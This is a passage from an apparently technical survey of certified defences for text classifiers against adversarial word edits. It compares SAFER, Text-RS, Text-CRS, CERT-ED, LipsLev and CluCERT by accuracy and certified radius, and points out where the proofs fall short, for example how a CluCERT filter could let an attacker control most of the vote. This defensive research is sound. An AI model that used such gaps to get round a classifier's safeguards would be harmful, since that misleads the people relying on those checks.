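Ye and colleagues varied the length of the longer lists for a CNN on IMDB.

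| Maximum words per list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Longer lists overlap more, which narrows the gap between the two accuracies, but they also include words less similar to the original. Accuracy falls much more when the replacements are unrelated to the original words. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested random replacement on a classifier that takes both an image and a text prompt. Corrupting 10% of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the vote from 100% to 75.7%, and corrupting 25% lowered it to 32.4%. When the noise affected only words added at the end, corrupting half of them left accuracy at 88.8%, but the certificate then covers only attacks on those added words.

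With BERT, Ye and colleagues reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB, even though the attacker could replace every word. In their tests, ordinary BERT's accuracy was 91% on clean text and 20.1% under TextFooler's attack. For the CNN, the gain over interval bounds was small on IMDB (81.2% against 79.7%) and larger on an Amazon dataset (24.9% against 14.0%). The method's main advantage over interval bounds is therefore that it works on BERT.

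The 87.35% holds only for an attacker who uses the defender's synonym table, which pairs words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, a stricter minimum than TextFooler's. Ye and colleagues' figure for interval bounds is about five points higher than the one Jia and colleagues measured with their own synonym sets, which suggests that this table is less demanding. RanMASK allows any replacement word but only at a few positions, while SAFER allows changes at every position but only to words from a list. An operator can't combine the two certificates, because each applies to a different voting system.

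SAFER's limit on the vote can't be improved without more knowledge of the model. Ye and colleagues prove that, for any observed vote, the worst case occurs for some classifier. A proof that treats the network as a black box can't rule out that classifier, even if the real one is much more robust.

### Noise on the embeddings

Two other methods add some or all of their noise after the words have become vectors. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, present Text-RS, which adds normally distributed noise to each embedding. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has a vote share of at least p and the runner-up at most q, no shift of one word's embedding shorter than

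r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

changes the verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, r is 1.28σ, so the program can measure the distance to each synonym and check that it is smaller. If several words change, the noise has to grow with the square root of their number. Covering 100 replacements takes ten times as much noise as covering one, and the classifier still has to recognise the review through it.

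Text-RS also bases each word's noise level, σ, on the distance to that word's furthest synonym. The proof assumes the same noise for both the original and the altered text, but swapping a word may change its noise. The experiments tested robustness only by measuring accuracy under attack. On IMDB, BERT with Text-RS had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and kept 38.3% under BERT-Attack, 3.1 points more than with RanMASK.

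Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, cover more than substitution by choosing a type of noise for each kind of edit:

| Edit | Noise |
|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | a stepped distribution that favours the closest synonyms |
| Reordering | random changes of position, all equally likely |
| Insertion | normally distributed noise on the embeddings |
| Deletion | random removal of embeddings |

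The reported certified accuracy averages 81.7% across different types of edits, using an LSTM and BERT on AG News, Amazon and IMDB. It can't be compared with SAFER's 87.35%, which is for synonym substitutions on IMDB.

The guarantees for insertion and deletion are also narrower than they sound. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) calculated how many insertions, deletions and substitutions anywhere in a text Text-CRS can certify against. For texts of more than two words, this certified radius was zero. A likely reason is that inserting one word near the beginning moves every later word by one position, which counts as a large change in a method that tracks positions.

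### Deleting words to cover insertions

CERT-ED solves the problem of shifted positions by deleting random words from each copy and closing the gaps. The idea comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which certified binary classifiers. The certificate covers edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

Suppose each copy loses every word with probability 0.9, and 90% of the copies vote "positive". The three possible edits have different effects:

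- If the attacker inserts a word, 90% of the new text's copies lose it again and look like copies of the original. At least 0.9 × 90% = 81% of the votes remain.
- If the attacker replaces a word, copies that lose it are the same for both texts. The other 10% may switch, so at least 80% remain.
- If the attacker deletes a word, the new text's copies match those copies of the original that lost the word. At least 80% of all the original's copies both lost it and voted "positive", and 0.8/0.9 gives 88.9%.

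Substitution does the most damage of any edit, so a certificate for r substitutions also covers r edits of any kind. At least 55.6% of the votes remain after four edits, but the guarantee falls below half, to 49.0%, after five, so the radius is 4. Masking the same share of a long text gives almost the same limit for substitutions alone, so covering insertions and deletions as well does not reduce the radius.

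Huang and colleagues tested RoBERTa with 4,000 copies for each certificate and a confidence level of 95%. With 90% of the words deleted, clean accuracy on IMDB was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary RoBERTa, and the median radius was 2. RanMASK at the same rate had the same median radius and an accuracy of 86.9%. Deletion was about three times as fast as RanMASK, presumably because the copies are shorter.

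On a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, the median radius was 6 and clean accuracy was 97.8%. The emails are about as long as the film reviews, averaging 228 words against 231, and the deletion rate was the same, so the difference must come from the task. A tenth of a spam email still looks like spam, but a tenth of a film review often gives no clear opinion. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on single words such as "not".

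### A certificate without random copies

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify robustness to character edits without sampling. Their method, LipsLev, computes a number G such that inserting, deleting or replacing one character can never change the margin by more than G. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With a margin of 1.7 and G = 0.8, the radius is 2, so no two edits can flip the verdict.

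G is the product of one factor per layer, and training divides each layer by its factor to keep G at 1 or below. A single classification then also produces the certificate, which has no probability of error. This took about 5 milliseconds on IMDB.

The speed comes with a large loss of accuracy. The best of the IMDB models classified only 74.6% of unaltered reviews correctly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every possible single-character edit, which took 130 seconds per review, and found that 67.4% of the reviews were robust to one edit. LipsLev certified 31.4% of the reviews, less than half of the robust ones. Trying every combination of two edits was too slow. For two edits, LipsLev certified 5.9% of the reviews and an attack left 59.8% correctly classified, so robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

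A radius of one or two characters covers typos and "st*pid", but replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits. The networks in these tests also had only one convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the method doesn't extend to transformers as it stands, because changing one character can alter how the text splits into tokens and no finite G exists for standard attention.

### Certificates for language models

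Voting suits a rented language model because it needs only the model's labels. According to Wang and colleagues, SelfDenoise, a 2024 method, had the language model fill in the gaps in masked texts before classifying them. But nobody checked whether the filled-in words kept the meaning, and the extra calls to the model made the method slow and expensive.

Their own method, CluCERT, posted in December 2025, replaces the model's guesses with a series of filters:

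1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
2. The program hides random words in the shortened text and fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet and other lists.
3. It discards copies whose overall meaning, according to BERT, is too far from the original.
4. It groups the remaining copies by similarity and keeps only the largest group.
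5. The language model labels these copies, and the program takes the majority and computes a radius.

Wang and colleagues calculated radii for GPT-3.5, using 1,000 copies of each of 2,000 texts per dataset. All the methods they compared included the first step.

| Method | Average radius on SST-2 | Average radius on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 |
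| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 |

CluCERT was also 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. At the tenth of a cent per query assumed earlier, labelling 1,000 copies would still cost about a dollar per review.

The radius of 1.58 words counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full review, so the certificate covers much less than the figure suggests. A single edit to the full review can change the ranking of its words and make the shortened versions differ in several places. The calculation also contains a factor like RanMASK's β, which Wang and colleagues set equal to the vote share, assuming that the attacker's choice of words is unrelated to how the copies vote.

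Two of the filters cause further problems. The proof assumes that hiding all the changed words makes the copies of the original and attacked texts identical. This is true when a blank mask replaces each hidden word, but may not be when a synonym does. If the attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "polite", the gap may be filled with a synonym of "polite", so the attack can affect copies that the proof counts as safe. Keeping only the largest group of copies also distorts the count. Suppose the attacker can alter 368 of 1,000 copies and the filter keeps 600. If those 600 include all the altered copies, the attacker controls 61% of the vote instead of 37%.

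CluCERT's radii are therefore better understood as measuring how stable the model's answers are than as certificates in the sense used here. Its filters may still be a good uncertified defence. On SST-2, a Vicuna model with CluCERT had a clean accuracy of 91.0%, and the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3% of the texts, compared with 52.3% for RanMASK. RanMASK's masks with β = 1 would give a language model a valid certificate if the model always gives the same answer to the same copy and the provider doesn't change the model. But a model not trained on masked text may classify the copies poorly.

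### Two words in a review of 231

The table brings together the main results for sentiment. Text-CRS is missing because its published average mixes several tasks and kinds of edit.

| Method | Model and dataset | Changes covered | Clean accuracy | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | BERT, IMDB | listed synonyms at every position | – | 87.35% certified accuracy |
| RanMASK, 80% masked | RoBERTa, SST-2 | any replacements | 81.4% | median radius 2, probably 1 |
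| RanMASK, 90% masked | RoBERTa, IMDB | any replacements | 86.9% | median radius 2 |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | RoBERTa, IMDB | any word edits | 88.3% | median radius 2 |
| Text-RS | BERT, IMDB | listed synonyms | 91.2% | none reported |
| LipsLev | CNN, IMDB | one character edit | 74.6% | 31.4% certified accuracy |
| CluCERT | GPT-3.5, SST-2 | replacements in a shortened text | – | average radius 1.58, not a full proof |

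A radius of 2 covers less than 1% of the words in an average IMDB review. In the earlier tests on undefended BERT, TextFooler changed the equivalent of about 13 words in a review of average length, and the PDP search changed about six. Both counts are well outside the certified radius, so the vote may still withstand such attacks, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

The deletion rate limits the certified radius, so longer texts don't help by themselves. When 90% of the words are deleted, only 47.8% of the copies (0.9⁷) exclude all seven words changed by an attacker, so even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six substitutions. Deleting 95% raises the limit to 13, but leaves only about 12 words of an average IMDB review.

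*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on text length, since long texts tolerate more deletions. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or removes words also changes the rate. The proof has to compare copies made at two different rates and assume the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote.

They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Going by the results for CERT-ED, that increase corresponds to only about five more words. There, the number of covered texts grew from about 10¹⁴ at a median radius of 2 on IMDB to 10³⁹ at a median radius of 6 on the spam emails, or roughly a million times for each additional edit.
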